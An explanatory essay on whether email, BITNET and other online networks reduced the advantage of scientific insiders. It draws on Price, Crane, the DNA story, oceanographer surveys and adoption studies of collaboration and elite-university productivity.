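# Whether email, preprint servers and online forums flattened scientific invisible colleges

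## What is an invisible college, and what would flattening one mean?

An invisible college is an informal network of researchers, usually at different institutions, who exchange ideas and results before publication. Members read one another's drafts, hear about unfinished experiments, and recommend one another for talks and jobs. A scientist outside the network may not learn of the same work until a journal publishes it months later. Since the 1980s, email, online forums and preprint servers (public archives where papers appear before, or without, a journal's peer review) have made it easy to send a draft to anyone. Many people expected these tools to flatten invisible colleges, that is, to reduce insiders' advantage over outsiders. Those with the most to gain were peripheral scientists, who are far from a field's centre because of their location, their institution's rank, or their lack of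 seniority or contacts. The question matters today for AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend, because researchers in that young field work on public forums, in private Slack workspaces and in shared offices in the San Francisco Bay Area.

### Price's and Crane's definitions

Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, set out the modern idea in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). Scientists were publishing far more than any of them could read, and Price argued that they coped by forming unofficial groups of at most about a hundred people. In a passage quoted in Harvey's *Social Research Glossary* (2012), he described this as "reducing a large group to a small select one". Members mailed each other preprints (the photocopied preprints of physics are the best-known example) and even "pre-preprints" of work in progress. They also met at a circuit of research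 centres and summer schools, so that within a few years the leading people had all worked with one another. They were more loyal to the group than to the university that paid them, and membership brought prestige. Price (1965) reached a similar group size by studying citations. Recent papers cite one another in clumps, and a typical clump was the work of about 100 authors, give or take a factor of two.

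The sociologist Diana Crane defined an invisible college more narrowly in *Invisible Colleges* (1972) as "a communication network of a subgroup of researchers within a research area". She studied 102 authors in mathematics and 221 in rural sociology, using questionnaires and publication records to trace who was in touch with whom. She found that a network of productive scientists linked otherwise separate groups of collaborators. A small share of the researchers produced a large share of the papers and innovations, and a few leaders in each area did much of the recruiting. She also concluded that scientists' positions in the network affected how much existing research they knew about and how quickly they heard news.

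Crane (1989), in *How Scientists Communicate*, looked back on her data as "very limited" and on her general model as, in a sense, highly speculative. The model described change over time, but the studies behind it had each looked at a field only once. They were designed to answer the more basic question of whether scientists in a research area had personal contact at all or simply read each other's papers. The evidence for personal contact has held up better. *The Science of Science* (2021) includes research showing that when a star scientist dies, her colleagues' careers can suffer, which would be unlikely if they had known her only from journals.

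### What members received early: the case of DNA

The search for the structure of DNA, ten years before Price's book, shows how valuable such contacts were. The competitors were Linus Pauling at the California Institute of Technology, Maurice Wilkins and Rosalind Franklin at King's College London, and James Watson and Francis Crick at the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge. Watson was 23 when he met Crick, who was 35 and still working on his doctorate. Watson and Crick did little laboratory work on the problem and relied on what other people told them.

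Pauling and his colleague Corey let their rivals Watson and Crick see the manuscript of a three-chain model of DNA before it was published, as Watson and Crick acknowledged in *A Structure for Deoxyribose Nucleic Acid* (1953). The model was wrong. Watson and Crick guessed that Pauling would need about six weeks to correct it, and they found the right structure in four weeks.

They also had news of other researchers' results. The Exploratorium, a science museum in San Francisco, describes in its annotated copy of the paper how Wilkins, an old friend of Crick's, showed Watson one of Franklin's X-ray photographs without her permission. Max Perutz, another Cavendish scientist, gave Crick a research council report that contained her unpublished measurements. Crick later said he learned from those data that the two chains run in opposite directions. Watson and Crick got criticism from Jerry Donohue,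 whom they thanked for constant advice, especially on the distances between atoms.

Introductions followed before the paper was in print. Max Delbrück, a leader of the biologists who worked on phages (viruses that infect bacteria), wrote to a funding official on Watson's behalf. Pauling telephoned the same official, who agreed to bring Watson over from England for a symposium on viruses. Pauling knew about the work because Watson and Crick had sent him their unpublished paper with the *Letter from James Watson and Francis Crick to Linus Pauling* (1953), dated 21 March. *Nature* printed the paper five weeks later.

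Pauling got that letter on another continent. Franklin, whose photographs and measurements had made the difference, worked in London. But King's barred women from the dining room and other social venues, and the museum's annotators conclude that this shut her out of the informal talk every scientist needs. Despite Pauling's fame, Wilkins and the head of the King's laboratory refused in 1952 to show him their photographs, and he could not press the point in person because the US State Department denied him a passport. A race for a great prize is not typical of science, since rivals guard things that colleagues share. Still, Franklin was clearly outside the conversation although she worked near its centre, while Pauling was mostly inside it from far away.

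Before email, newcomers could join such networks, usually by showing up in person. Harvey notes that the sociologist Nicholas Mullins began his reworking of Price's idea with the example of Delbrück's phage group. According to the memoir *Max Ludwig Henning Delbrück*, Delbrück started a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor in 1945, with an admission test in mathematics. The course ran for 26 years and took more than 400 students. At least 30 of the 130 or so people who attended the first ten courses became recognised phage workers or bacterial geneticists. Delbrück's first research meeting, in 1947, drew eight people.

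### The death of distance

Frances Cairncross, a journalist at *The Economist*, gave the best-known statement of what cheap communication would do in her book *The Death of Distance* (1997). In *Byte ride to everywhere*, a newspaper article that accompanied the book, she wrote that ships, cars and planes cost more the further they travel, but that for electronic communications "extra distance will eventually be irrelevant to cost". BT had charged £3.30 for a three-minute call from London to New York in 1986, and by the time of the article it charged just under 63p. Cairncross was right about the cost of sending a message, and the wider predictions are inferences from that claim.

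One of them, about geography, was that borders would matter less and people could work from anywhere in any job that needs only a keyboard and a screen. Another was about hierarchy. Cairncross expected the cost of entry to fall wherever the barrier had been the cost of finding or distributing information, so that ordinary people would get hold of what only experts had known. Mike Mills, who reviewed the book for the *Washington Post*, listed among its predictions that small companies would compete globally with large ones.

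She was writing about business and society, but the argument also applies to science. A physicist who pays for copying and postage has to choose who gets a draft, and will probably choose people whose opinion counts. Once an extra copy costs nothing, that reason for choosing disappears, and a lecturer in a small department on the other side of the world can read the draft on the same day as a professor at Harvard.

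Price's account gives a reason to doubt this. He argues that the group stays small because a person can keep up with only so many others, and cheaper communication doesn't give anyone more time. If anything, researchers who receive ten times as many drafts have to be choosier, and a famous name or university is a quick way to choose. Cairncross partly anticipated this problem. She warned that free distribution would produce a flood of information, and predicted that companies would compete for attention with worldwide brands and celebrity promoters. A prestigious university is something like a brand. The extra output, readers or citations that come with such an institution or name, for work of similar quality, can be called elite advantage, and cheaper communication does not necessarily reduce it.

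Distance can matter less while rank matters as much as before. The economist Deirdre McCloskey thought this had already happened by the time the web arrived. In *Invisible Colleges and Economics*, McCloskey (1991) complained that the experts in a speciality, who "live in faraway places like Bologna or College Park", had come to decide hiring, curriculum and promotion in departments they did not belong to. By her account, deans no longer read a candidate's work and relied on letters from these specialists; one university in Pennsylvania asked for 40. The essay is a polemic with little data, but it is quite possible for a network spread around the globe to have more power over careers than colleagues in the same department.

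### Five questions

"Flattening" can mean several things, and a new tool may well cause one without the others. It helps to consider them separately because the evidence for each differs in kind.

| Question | What flattening would look like | Data that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Who can read new work? | Peripheral scientists see a paper as early as insiders do | Dates on which drafts reached people; downloads by country and institution |
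| Who can join the discussion? | Outsiders post, and insiders answer them | Archives of mailing lists and forums |
| Who finds collaborators? | More joint papers between central and peripheral institutions | Authors' addresses, before and after an institution joined a network |
| Whose work do others cite? | Citations depend less on name and address, for work of similar quality | Citation counts, with a separate measure of quality |
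| Who sets the agenda? | Insiders take up problems and methods that outsiders propose | Histories of where topics began; records of hiring, funding and invitations |

Online contact could also redraw the groups themselves, by splitting a field into communities that talk mostly among themselves (balkanization).

Access to papers is the easiest item to improve, but it may achieve little alone. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins followed a new kind of gas laser from the Canadian defence laboratory that announced it in 1970 to seven laboratories in Britain. The device was small and fairly cheap, and there was soon a considerable literature on it. Yet nobody Collins spoke to had built a working one from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports. The laboratories that succeeded learned from visits, telephone calls and people who changed jobs. Often the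 source laboratory did not know which details mattered. One team could not machine the electrodes to the precise curves it had received as equations, while an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail for electrodes with complete success.

Distance was not the main obstacle here either. Know-how crossed the Atlantic but hardly moved between British universities. Excluding the one government laboratory that helped everybody, the British laboratories made fifteen possible pairs, and in eight of them the two laboratories did not know of each other's interest in the laser. When Collins told them, they arranged no new contacts. He blamed competition, since small laboratories feared that bigger ones would take their ideas and get results faster. Collins did not claim that these laboratories formed a social group, let alone an invisible college. Getting a difficult laser to work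 also surely involves more unwritten skill than a theorem does. But he argued that all knowledge, however pure, is partly tacit, and that questionnaires and citation links of the kind Crane used will miss the tacit part. Most of the data in the table will miss it too.

Agenda-setting leaves the fewest traces. Until 1944 most phage researchers used strains they had isolated themselves, so they could hardly compare results. Delbrück then negotiated the "phage treaty", an agreement to concentrate on seven phages that all infect the same strain of bacteria. The treaty probably helped the field a great deal. A biologist elsewhere could have read every resulting paper, and even been cited for work on the seven phages, without having had any say in choosing them.

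### Two measures

The Gini coefficient describes how unequally people or papers share something, such as citations. It is 0 when all have the same and approaches 1 when one has everything. For N papers, where paper i has xi citations:

G = (sum over all ordered pairs of |xi − xj|) / (2 × N² × mean)

Take five papers with 0, 0, 1, 4 and 15 citations. The total is 20 and the mean is 4. There are ten ways to pair the papers, and the differences within the pairs are 0, 1, 4, 15, 1, 4, 15, 3, 14 and 11, which add up to 68. Ordered pairs count each difference twice, which makes 136. The denominator is 2 × 25 × 4 = 200, so G = 0.68. (If one paper had all 20 citations, G would be 0.8, the most that five papers can reach; the ceiling rises towards 1 as N grows.)

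The coefficient is 0.68 whether the paper with 15 citations comes from Princeton or from an unknown author, so it doesn't show who is being cited. It also depends on which papers are counted. If a new server lets five more people post papers and nobody cites them, G rises to 0.84, although no reader has changed habits and no earlier paper has lost a citation.

The gravity model is for distance. In its simplest form, the number of ties between places i and j, for instance joint papers between two cities, is

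ties = k × (size of i) × (size of j) / distance^b

where size might be the number of scientists in each city and k is a constant that sets the overall level. The exponent b gives the strength of distance. If b = 1, a pair of cities twice as far apart has half as many joint papers, other things equal. If b = 0.5, doubling the distance leaves about 71 per cent of them, and if b = 0, distance makes no difference. The death of distance, taken strictly, means that b falls towards zero over the years. A rise in long-distance collaboration is weaker evidence than it looks, because k may have gone up with b unchanged. Near and distant pairs then both double their joint papers, and the near ones keep their lead.

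In international trade, where Cairncross's phrase caught on, economists have struggled to find the expected decline in the effect of distance. Jacks (2009), in *Revisiting the death of distance*, cites a 1995 warning from Leamer and Levinsohn that the effect of distance on trade patterns was not diminishing. Science could be different because ideas, unlike goods, don't have to be shipped. The equation also needs a separate term for rank, because without one b could fall to zero even if nearly all long-distance papers were collaborations between famous universities.

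## Did email help scientists outside the inner circle?

Oceanographers had good reason to take up email early, because their data come from places like the polar ice caps and the equatorial Pacific, and a single project can involve hundreds of researchers in many countries. By the early 1990s, about 4,000 people subscribed to SCIENCEnet, a commercial network for ocean and earth scientists, with mailboxes in 45 countries, in Antarctica and on ships at sea. Earlier research, such as Carley and Wendt's 1991 study of email among the researchers behind the AI system Soar, had looked at which channels scientists used for different kinds of information. In *Returns to Science*, Hesse, Sproull and colleagues (1993) asked whether scientists who used a network more also did better in their work, and whether the difference was larger for those on the periphery.

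### Surveys of scientists who used email

In September 1988, researchers sent 93 questions to 338 SCIENCEnet users, and 257 replied. The researchers measured success in three ways: papers in refereed journals during the previous year, professional recognition (awards and seats on major committees, editorial boards and national advisory committees), and the number of physical oceanographers the respondent knew.

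Publications, recognition and acquaintances all increased with use of the network. Hesse and colleagues controlled for seniority, subfield, time spent on research, and the prestige and location of the respondent's institution. They found moderate effects: a scientist one standard deviation above average in network use was about 0.28 standard deviations above average in papers, 0.27 in recognition and 0.31 in acquaintances. (Use, papers and acquaintances are on logarithmic scales.) Users above the median had published 2.7 papers in the past year and knew 72 oceanographers, compared with 1.8 papers and 46 oceanographers for users below it. The heaviest users knew 145 oceanographers but had published only 1.5 papers. They spent 43 per cent of their time on planning and administration, so much of their email was probably about running projects.

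The evidence on peripheral scientists is weaker. Hesse and colleagues counted oceanographers as peripheral if they were young, worked more than five miles from the coast or outside the contiguous United States, or belonged to a subfield other than physical oceanography. These scientists might gain more from a network because the others already have easy access to instruments, data and colleagues. Or the most productive scientists might make the best use of any new resource and pull further ahead. The link between network use and success was stronger for the peripheral group in eight of nine comparisons, but only two differences were large enough to deserve attention. Papers rose faster with network use among inland scientists, and recognition rose faster among younger ones. Chance alone would produce a difference of either size about 7% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold, and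 one or two results this close to the threshold are not surprising among nine comparisons.

The hypothesis was also rather hard to disprove. Network use mattered more among senior scientists when it came to using remote sensing, then a new technique. Hesse and colleagues took this as a gain for peripheral scientists too, since older scientists tend to adopt new methods late. If both youth and age can make a scientist peripheral, it is hard to see what result would have counted against the hypothesis. Hesse and colleagues did concede that everyone in their sample was close to the centre of the field by wider standards. Someone further out, such as a college teacher of ocean science, has little use for a bulletin board of research-ship schedules.

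A more basic difficulty is that a correlation between email use and output doesn't show which caused which. Email may have helped people write papers, but a well-known oceanographer also receives more requests and invitations, many of them by email. Money could also explain both email use and output. SCIENCEnet charged a monthly fee plus usage, and most subscribers paid from research grants or departmental funds, so a scientist with a large grant could afford more research and more time online.

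How scientists used email adds to the doubt. Using it for the discipline's committee work was most closely associated with papers and recognition, but a scientist has to be on a committee before email can help with that work. Scientists who used the network more to browse for new ideas and people knew more oceanographers but had, if anything, less recognition. Hesse and colleagues acknowledged that this kind of research cannot prove cause, because nobody could randomly assign scientists to work with or without network access.

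Interviews show better how email changed people's work, though not how much. Walsh and Bayma (1996), in *Computer-Networks and Scientific Work*, interviewed 67 scientists in four fields and found that use differed substantially between fields. *The Virtual College* (1996), by the same two sociologists, reported new patterns of collaboration, more communication within collaborations and some effects on peripheral scientists. It added that these changes depended heavily on what kind of access people had and on the social setting where email was introduced.

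*A Study of Social Organization in Science in the Age of Computer-Mediated-Communication* (Roehrs, 1997), a doctoral thesis, is the survey that bears most directly on invisible colleges. It identified 101 researchers in the United States who worked on excessive daytime sleepiness, a small medical field, and asked them whom they contacted about their work at least three times a year. About half replied, and 79 per cent of those used email or other online media to discuss their work. The replies produced a network of 47 connected scientists, five small separate groups and 39 people with no links. Six scientists at the centre of the network scored significantly higher than the rest on informal communication and on intellectual influence.

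Roehrs concluded that online discussion had brought in more people, particularly peripheral ones, and that the invisible college was still there. Informal news now spread through conversations on the networks as well as through the six. This seems believable, but Roehrs studied the field only once, a weakness Crane also saw in her own work. The claim that the social organisation "has not changed" comes from a comparison with earlier studies of other fields. Half of the researchers did not answer, so some of the 39 isolates may have had contacts that nobody reported.

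Any advantage that email gave to outsiders may also have been temporary. In the early 1990s junior scientists tended to use computer networks more than their seniors, perhaps to make up for the conversations they were missing. By 2003 nearly all scientists in western Europe used email and the web, and senior researchers relied on them more than junior ones, although younger people still used them more than older people of the same rank. Once everyone in an invisible college uses email, outsiders need it to take part, but it no longer gives them an advantage.

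### How an adoption study works

Economists have partly addressed the problem of establishing cause by using adoption studies, which track institutions before and after they joined a network and compare them with others that joined at different times. They have mostly used BITNET, which began in May 1981 with a link between the City University of New York and Yale. It offered email, file transfer and mailing lists, and was open to scholars in every subject, unlike the networks that served only defence research or computer science. By 1991 it linked about 1,400 organisations in almost 50 countries.

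Wernsdorf, Nagler and Watzinger (2022), in *ICT, Collaboration, and Innovation*, describe how a university joined the network. It leased a telephone line to an existing member and agreed to serve as an entry point for the next one. Distance still mattered because longer lines cost more. The director of the computing centre usually made the decision to join. This matters for an adoption study because a chemist with many distant collaborators could not simply sign up, whereas an oceanographer could sign up for SCIENCEnet.

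Invented numbers can show how the calculation works. Suppose that 1,000 pairs of universities join the network in 1985 and another 1,000 join in 1989. Between 1984 and 1987, the early pairs go from 4 joint papers a year to 9, and the late pairs go from 2 to 4. The early pairs are 5 papers ahead in 1987, but they were already 2 ahead before they had email. They gained 5 papers while the late pairs gained 2, so the estimated effect of the network is 3. This estimate is right only if the early pairs would also have gained 2 without the network, an assumption economists call parallel trends. Economists can't observe what would have happened, but they can check whether the two groups' output changed by similar amounts before the early pairs joined.

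Agrawal and Goldfarb (2006), in *Restructuring Research*, applied the method to electrical engineering, in a paper that reached its final published form in 2008. They collected 16,495 papers from seven leading journals between 1981 and 1991 and noted the universities of the authors. The 270 American universities among them make 36,315 possible pairs. For universities i and j in year t, their equation was in essence

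joint paper = β × (both have BITNET) + α × (research inputs) + pair effect + year effect + error

The left side is 1 if the two universities published at least one paper together that year and 0 otherwise. The pair effect controls for whatever stays constant about a pair, such as the distance between the universities or long-standing ties between two departments. The year effect controls for changes that affected all pairs at once. Research inputs include spending on electrical engineering and the number of doctorates. After these controls, β is the change in a pair's chance of publishing together once both had the network.

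In years when both universities in a pair had BITNET, about 31 pairs in 10,000 published together, compared with about 7 in 10,000 when at least one lacked it. Adopting BITNET accounts for an estimated increase of just under 7 per 10,000, a little more than a quarter of the gap. The rest reflects the kind of universities that joined, their growing research budgets and the general rise of collaboration. A survey taken at a single date has no good way to separate these factors from the network's effect.

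### Who gained from BITNET

Agrawal and Goldfarb estimated that collaboration rose by about 40 per cent on average, and they checked in several ways whether BITNET was responsible. Collaboration did not start to rise before universities connected, as it should have if ambitious universities had been buying computers and seeking partners at the same time. It rose in the year after adoption and more strongly in the second and third years. It did not rise when only one university in a pair had joined, which makes sense if email was the cause, because both needed a connection to use it.

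They then divided the universities into three groups of 90 by how much money each received between 1977 and 1980 from the National Science Foundation, the main American funder of basic science. The gains differed greatly between the groups.

| Ranks of the two universities | Possible pairs | Pairs with any joint paper, 1981–1991 | Change in pairs publishing together each year, per 10,000, once both had BITNET |
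|---|---|---|---|
| Top and top | 4,005 | 200 | −16 (could easily be chance) |
| Top and middle | 8,100 | 89 | +18 |
| Top and bottom | 8,100 | 51 | +1 (could easily be chance) |
| Middle and middle | 4,005 | 17 | +5 (weak evidence) |
| Middle and bottom | 8,100 | 18 | 0 |
| Bottom and bottom | 4,005 | 8 | −4 (weak evidence) |

The chance of a joint paper between a top university and a middle-ranked one rose by 133 per cent. Agrawal and Goldfarb detected no gain for pairs of top universities, which had the most research to collaborate on, or for universities in the bottom third. The pattern held when they ranked universities in other ways, such as by the Carnegie Foundation's classification.

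The third column of the table is a reason for some caution. Only 89 of the 8,100 pairs of a top and a middle-ranked university ever published together in these journals, so the best-known result in this literature rests on fairly few partnerships. The estimate of how much the middle-ranked universities gained in total is less certain. After joining, they each published about 0.23 more papers a year in the seven journals, or roughly one extra paper every four years, and this increase is significant only at the 90 per cent level. Agrawal and Goldfarb said they were especially cautious about it. They also could not tell whether BITNET made engineers more productive overall, because the seven journals publish a more or less fixed number of papers, and more space for one university leaves less for others.

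Another possible explanation is that middle-ranked universities were already rising. Federal policy had favoured them for decades. The ten largest research institutions' share of federal research funds fell from 37 per cent in 1958 to 20 per cent by 1990, and most of the difference went to the middle tier. The spread of personal computers and the typesetting program TeX in the 1980s could also have contributed. Agrawal and Goldfarb reply that collaboration rose too soon after each university connected to BITNET for these slower changes to explain it. That seems right, but they could not clearly separate a university's decision to connect from its researchers' wish to collaborate. They say that BITNET "facilitated (rather than caused)" the increase.

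### Why email helped neighbours most

BITNET increased collaboration between top and middle-ranked universities most when they were close together, although distant universities should gain the most if email makes distance irrelevant. It raised the number of pairs that published together each year by about 142 per 10,000 when the two universities were within 100 kilometres of each other, compared with between 12 and 23 per 10,000 at greater distances. Agrawal and Goldfarb mention two nearby pairs, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Northeastern University in the Boston area, and the University of Pennsylvania and Drexel University in Philadelphia.

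These are rates per pair, and few pairs of universities are so close together. If one pair in fifty were within 100 kilometres (a guess that roughly fits the overall estimate), the more distant pairs would still account for over four-fifths of the extra collaboration. So email did bring distant engineers together. Apart from the jump for close neighbours, the effect did not decline steadily with distance, and it was about as large beyond 3,000 kilometres as between 100 and 500. Even so, a middle-ranked university with a famous neighbour had a far better chance of a new partnership than one without.

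Distance clearly mattered over the period as a whole. In another calculation, Agrawal and Goldfarb related the total number of joint papers by each pair of universities to the distance between them, their size and their research activity. The gravity model's exponent b was about 0.47, so an otherwise similar pair twice as far apart would have about 72 per cent as many joint papers. Because this estimate covers all eleven years together, it cannot show whether b was falling.

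Email may be useful even to people who can meet for lunch, because neighbours have more to write about. Email saves more money on each exchange between Boston and California than on one across the Charles River, but engineers who see each other every week may have many more exchanges. They can settle what to do in person and send the data files afterwards. Agrawal and Goldfarb also note that ideas for joint work often come out of unplanned conversation. The economists Gaspar and Glaeser argued in 1998 that for such reasons electronic communication might be worth more to people who also meet.

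Email made it much easier to exchange drafts, data and comments, which is mainly what people need to do to continue a collaboration. It did less to help them start one, which requires finding each other, discovering a shared problem and coming to trust each other's work. Email would therefore have helped most where people had already done these things, for example because they lived in the same city.

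Agrawal and Goldfarb traced the careers of researchers behind 163 of the collaborations and found that a significant fraction had once worked at the same institution, most of them as professor and student or professor and postdoctoral researcher. These past ties seemed to matter more for distant partners than for close ones. The sample is small, and they drew no firm conclusions, but it suggests that a new professor at a middle-ranked university could use BITNET to keep working with a former supervisor at a famous one. If so, the network would have extended the invisible college to people its members had trained, and done much less for researchers with no earlier connection to them.

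### Life scientists, patents and a faster network

Other adoption studies also found that networks had some effect, but they differ on where. Wernsdorf and colleagues note that two 2010 papers on academic life scientists, one by Winkler and colleagues and one by Ding and colleagues, found some evidence that BITNET raised publication rates. Ding, Levin, Stephan and Winkler also found that women gained more than men, and that scientists at lower-ranked institutions gained more than those at elite ones. The result for women is plausible because joining an email list didn't require access to a place like the dining room at King's, where Franklin was excluded from the conversation. In both respects, the life sciences fit better with the hope that people with the fewest contacts gain the most from a new way of making them.

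Wernsdorf and colleagues studied patents instead of papers. They counted university patents by inventors who lived within 15 miles of a university, and compared areas around universities that had joined BITNET with areas around those that had not yet joined. After a university connected, patents rose by 0.3 a year per 100,000 residents, about a third of the average for connected universities. Another statistical model, which copes better with the many universities that hardly patented, gives an increase of only 11 per cent. More than half of the increase came from teams with at least one new member. Patents by teams with members at different BITNET universities grew the most in proportion, to several times a very low starting level, but other team patents added more in total.

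These gains came almost entirely from universities in less densely populated areas. At first sight this contradicts the finding about neighbours in electrical engineering. But a rural university is not necessarily a peripheral one: Cornell is in a small town in upstate New York and is a leading research university. Wernsdorf and colleagues also found that universities with above-average patenting before BITNET accounted for the effect. So it looks as if the network mostly helped capable inventors who had few colleagues nearby, and there is little sign that it created new centres of invention. The additional patents were somewhat less novel and received fewer citations on average. (Counting patents per resident also makes a few extra patents look larger in a small town than in a city.)

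The study that fits least well is about NSFNET, the faster network that the National Science Foundation built from 1985 to link its supercomputers and then opened to universities generally. Goldstein (2020), in *Communication Costs in Science*, followed 108 leading American institutions in 20 fields from 1981 to 1999. After connection, citations per paper rose by about 0.55 from an average of 5.65, or roughly 10 per cent. Allowing each institution its own long-term trend reduces the estimate to 4 per cent. The number of papers did not rise. Institutions at the middle and top of the group gained about equally, while those at the bottom did not gain. Goldstein found no significant evidence that pairs of institutions collaborated more. The abstract of the published version (Goldstein, 2024) includes the citation result but not the collaboration result.

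Much of the disagreement may come from which institutions each study sampled. Goldstein's 108 institutions are roughly the top of the American research system. Agrawal and Goldfarb's middle group ranked from 91st to 180th, so most of it probably lies outside Goldstein's data, and many of Goldstein's middle-ranked institutions would belong to their top group. They too found no increase in collaboration between pairs of top universities. On this reading the two results are compatible, because most of the partnerships that grew under BITNET involved institutions outside Goldstein's data.

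At least 98 of Goldstein's institutions also joined BITNET at some point, and many of them must have had email before NSFNET reached them, so for these universities NSFNET was an improved connection rather than the first one. The NSFNET dates are also less exact. Goldstein knew when each regional network connected to the national one, but not always when a campus joined its regional network, and errors of a year or two would make a real effect harder to detect.

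An adoption study can also miss most of a network's effect if the network changes everyone's habits at almost the same time. The year effect in the equation absorbs most of the change, and the estimate shows only what the early members gained from their head start. By Goldstein's dates, 89 of the 108 institutions connected in 1986 or 1987. *Scientific teams and institutional collaborations*, which covers the top 110 American universities over the same years, instead looks at the trend for all of them together. It finds that scientific teams spread across distant institutions faster from about 1990, and hypothesizes that NSFNET and its links to Europe and Japan had made collaboration cheaper. This approach could detect an effect that reached every university at once, but the trend could equally reflect cheaper flights, larger projects or anything else that changed around 1990.

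The adoption studies also differ in which universities they compare. The older design uses universities that joined early as a comparison group for those that joined late. This can distort the estimate if a network's benefits build up over several years, as they did in Agrawal and Goldfarb's study. Wernsdorf and colleagues instead compared each university only with others that had yet to join, and they got similar results from several newer methods. Their design is the most careful of the group, although it measures patents, which are further than joint papers from what an invisible college does. It seems fairly certain that the networks had some effect on collaboration, but the exact size of that effect is less certain.

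### Is a junior partner an insider?

Agrawal and Goldfarb put the word "democratization" in their title, and Ira Fuchs, a founder of BITNET, told them that part of its purpose had been to "democratize connectivity". But they suggest a less egalitarian result, in which the network let universities specialise, much as countries do when trade becomes cheaper. Researchers at a top university would win the grants, supervise the lasers and robots, and present the results at international conferences. Their partners elsewhere would receive the data by file transfer and do the analysis or computing. They offer this as one possible mechanism, and it can't be confirmed from authors' addresses, which don't show how two universities divided the work or which one the idea came from.

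Even a junior role in a collaboration is useful. An engineer at Drexel who publishes with colleagues at Penn gets a paper in a leading journal, a better record for the next grant application and somebody to ask when an experiment fails. Collins's laser builders needed that last kind of help. BITNET therefore did flatten access to collaborators somewhat, but the benefit extended only as far as the middle third of these universities.

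The case that email gave outsiders influence over the agenda is much weaker. If the person with the grant and the laser chooses the problem, the partner has joined the work without gaining any say over its direction. Email could also have widened the circle while making its centre more important. If a top university takes on three middle-ranked partners that do not work with one another, each partner is better connected than before, but so is the top university, and news among the three has to pass through it.

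A junior partnership could also be a step towards independence. If so, middle-ranked universities should eventually have produced more work alone or with one another. In the BITNET data, collaboration between middle-ranked universities did rise, but the evidence is weak and only 17 such pairs ever published together. Output and careers over a longer period are a better test, and in economics Kim, Morse and Zingales found that the productivity benefit of working at an elite university had disappeared by the 1990s. For electrical engineers in the 1980s, the safer conclusion is that email helped more of them publish with the leading universities, but the universities with the money and equipment may well have continued to choose the problems.

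## Did elite universities lose their advantage?

If email lets an engineer at a middle-ranked university work with colleagues at a leading one, it should matter less which of the two employs her. In *Are elite universities losing their competitive edge?*, Kim, Morse and Zingales (2009) tested this idea on their fellow economists by comparing how much the same person published while working at a top North American university and while working elsewhere. Economists published more at the top universities in the 1970s, but not in the 1990s.

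### Separating a university from the people it hires

Economists at Harvard publish more than economists at most other universities. Harvard may make them more productive, or it may hire people who would publish a lot anywhere. Following economists who move helps to separate the two explanations. Suppose that Ann writes 3 pages a year at a state university while Ben writes 6 at an elite one. They swap jobs, and now Ann writes 5 pages and Ben writes 4. Each writes 2 more pages a year at the elite university than at the state one. So the university accounted for 2 pages of the original 3-page gap, and Ben's higher productivity accounted for the other page.

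Kim and colleagues did this for thousands of people at once by using fixed effects. A fixed effect is a single number that stands for everything about a person or place that stays the same, including things nobody can measure, such as talent. In outline, their equation was

output in a year = person's fixed effect + university's fixed effect for that decade + career stage and rank + error

A university's effect is how many more pages a person writes there than the same person would write outside the top 25. People who never move also affect the estimates. If their output changes from one decade to the next by more than their age would predict, the model counts that as a change in the university's effect.

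Kim and colleagues studied 3,262 economics and finance academics who had held a permanent-track or visiting post at one of 25 leading universities between 1970 and 2001. They compiled the academics' job histories from CVs and university archives. They dated each article to when its author was probably writing it, because papers often appear after the author has changed universities.

They measured output in pages across 41 journals, adjusted to the page length of the *American Economic Review*. They divided each article's pages by its number of authors and multiplied the result by a weight based on how often other articles cited a page of that journal. A 20-page article by two authors in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, which had a weight of 0.8 in the 1990s, gave each author 20 / 2 × 0.8 = 8 pages. The average was about 3 pages per person per year, but at least half of the individual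 yearly totals were zero.

### The benefit by decade

| | 1970s | 1980s | 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of a top-25 university in economics, pages a year | +0.84 | +0.49 | −0.48 |
| Effect of a top-25 university in finance, pages a year | +1.03 | +0.44 | −0.28 (could be chance) |
| Economics departments with a clearly positive effect | 17 | 9 | 2 |
| Economics departments with a clearly negative effect | 5 | 4 | 9 |
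| Average output at the top 25 minus average output elsewhere, pages a year | 0.55 | 1.38 | 1.44 |

In the 1970s, an economist who moved to a top-five university could expect to produce 1.68 more pages a year, when the average was 2.79. Harvard's economics department had one of the steepest falls in this benefit, from +2.1 pages in the 1970s to −1.8 in the 1990s. The NBER's *Are Elite Universities Losing Their Competitive Edge?* (2006), which summarizes an earlier version of the research, estimates that moving to Harvard from outside the top 25 almost doubled a researcher's output in the 1970s. The decline also appears when Kim and colleagues count only the top five or top ten universities as elite, and when they use citations instead of weighted pages.

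A negative effect means that, according to the model, Harvard's economists would have published more somewhere else. They may still have published more than other economists. Some of the effect may come from work that the measure doesn't count. For example, Harvard's finance group has a negative effect in all three decades, perhaps because its members write teaching cases.

### Were nearby colleagues the reason?

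Kim and colleagues argue that researchers used to need good colleagues in their own department, and that better communication let them get the same help from a distance. Their most direct evidence is the effect of colleagues' output. In the 1970s, a researcher wrote 0.16 more pages a year for each extra page a year that their productive colleagues averaged. The figure was 0.12 in the 1980s and −0.13 in the 1990s. Colleagues who published nothing seemed to hold a department back in all three decades, so colleagues still had an influence.

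Researchers at top-25 universities also wrote a larger share of their papers with people outside the top 25. Of their papers in the 41 journals, about 32 per cent had such a co-author in the early 1970s, and 61 per cent did in 2004. The share written by several authors at one university stayed at around 6 per cent.

Their evidence on salaries rests on the idea that if working at a great department makes people more productive, they should accept lower pay to be there, and the university can keep the difference. When the benefit shrinks, the university has to pay more. Pay did tend to rise more at universities where the benefit fell further. For each page a year by which a university's effect on output declined, full professors' salaries rose by an extra $2,917 and assistant professors' by $1,386. But the salary figures cover professors in all subjects, not just economists, and the relationship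 explains less than a tenth of the variation in pay rises.

The argument is weakest where it attributes these results to the internet. When Kim and co-authors added the quality of colleagues to their model, the counts did not change: 17 economics departments had a positive effect in the 1970s and only two in the 1990s. If the loss of help from nearby colleagues had caused the decline, this adjustment should have removed much of it. Kim and co-authors concede that colleagues do not fully explain the decline.

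Kim and colleagues also have no data on when each department got email. The BITNET studies are more convincing about cause because they have data of this kind. The timing fits email only loosely. Most of the fall in the benefit of being at an elite university came between the 1980s and the 1990s, but the benefit was already shrinking in the 1980s, and co-authorship with people outside the top 25 rose gradually from the early 1970s. Kim and colleagues mention cheaper flights and telephone calls, fax machines and overnight mail as earlier causes.

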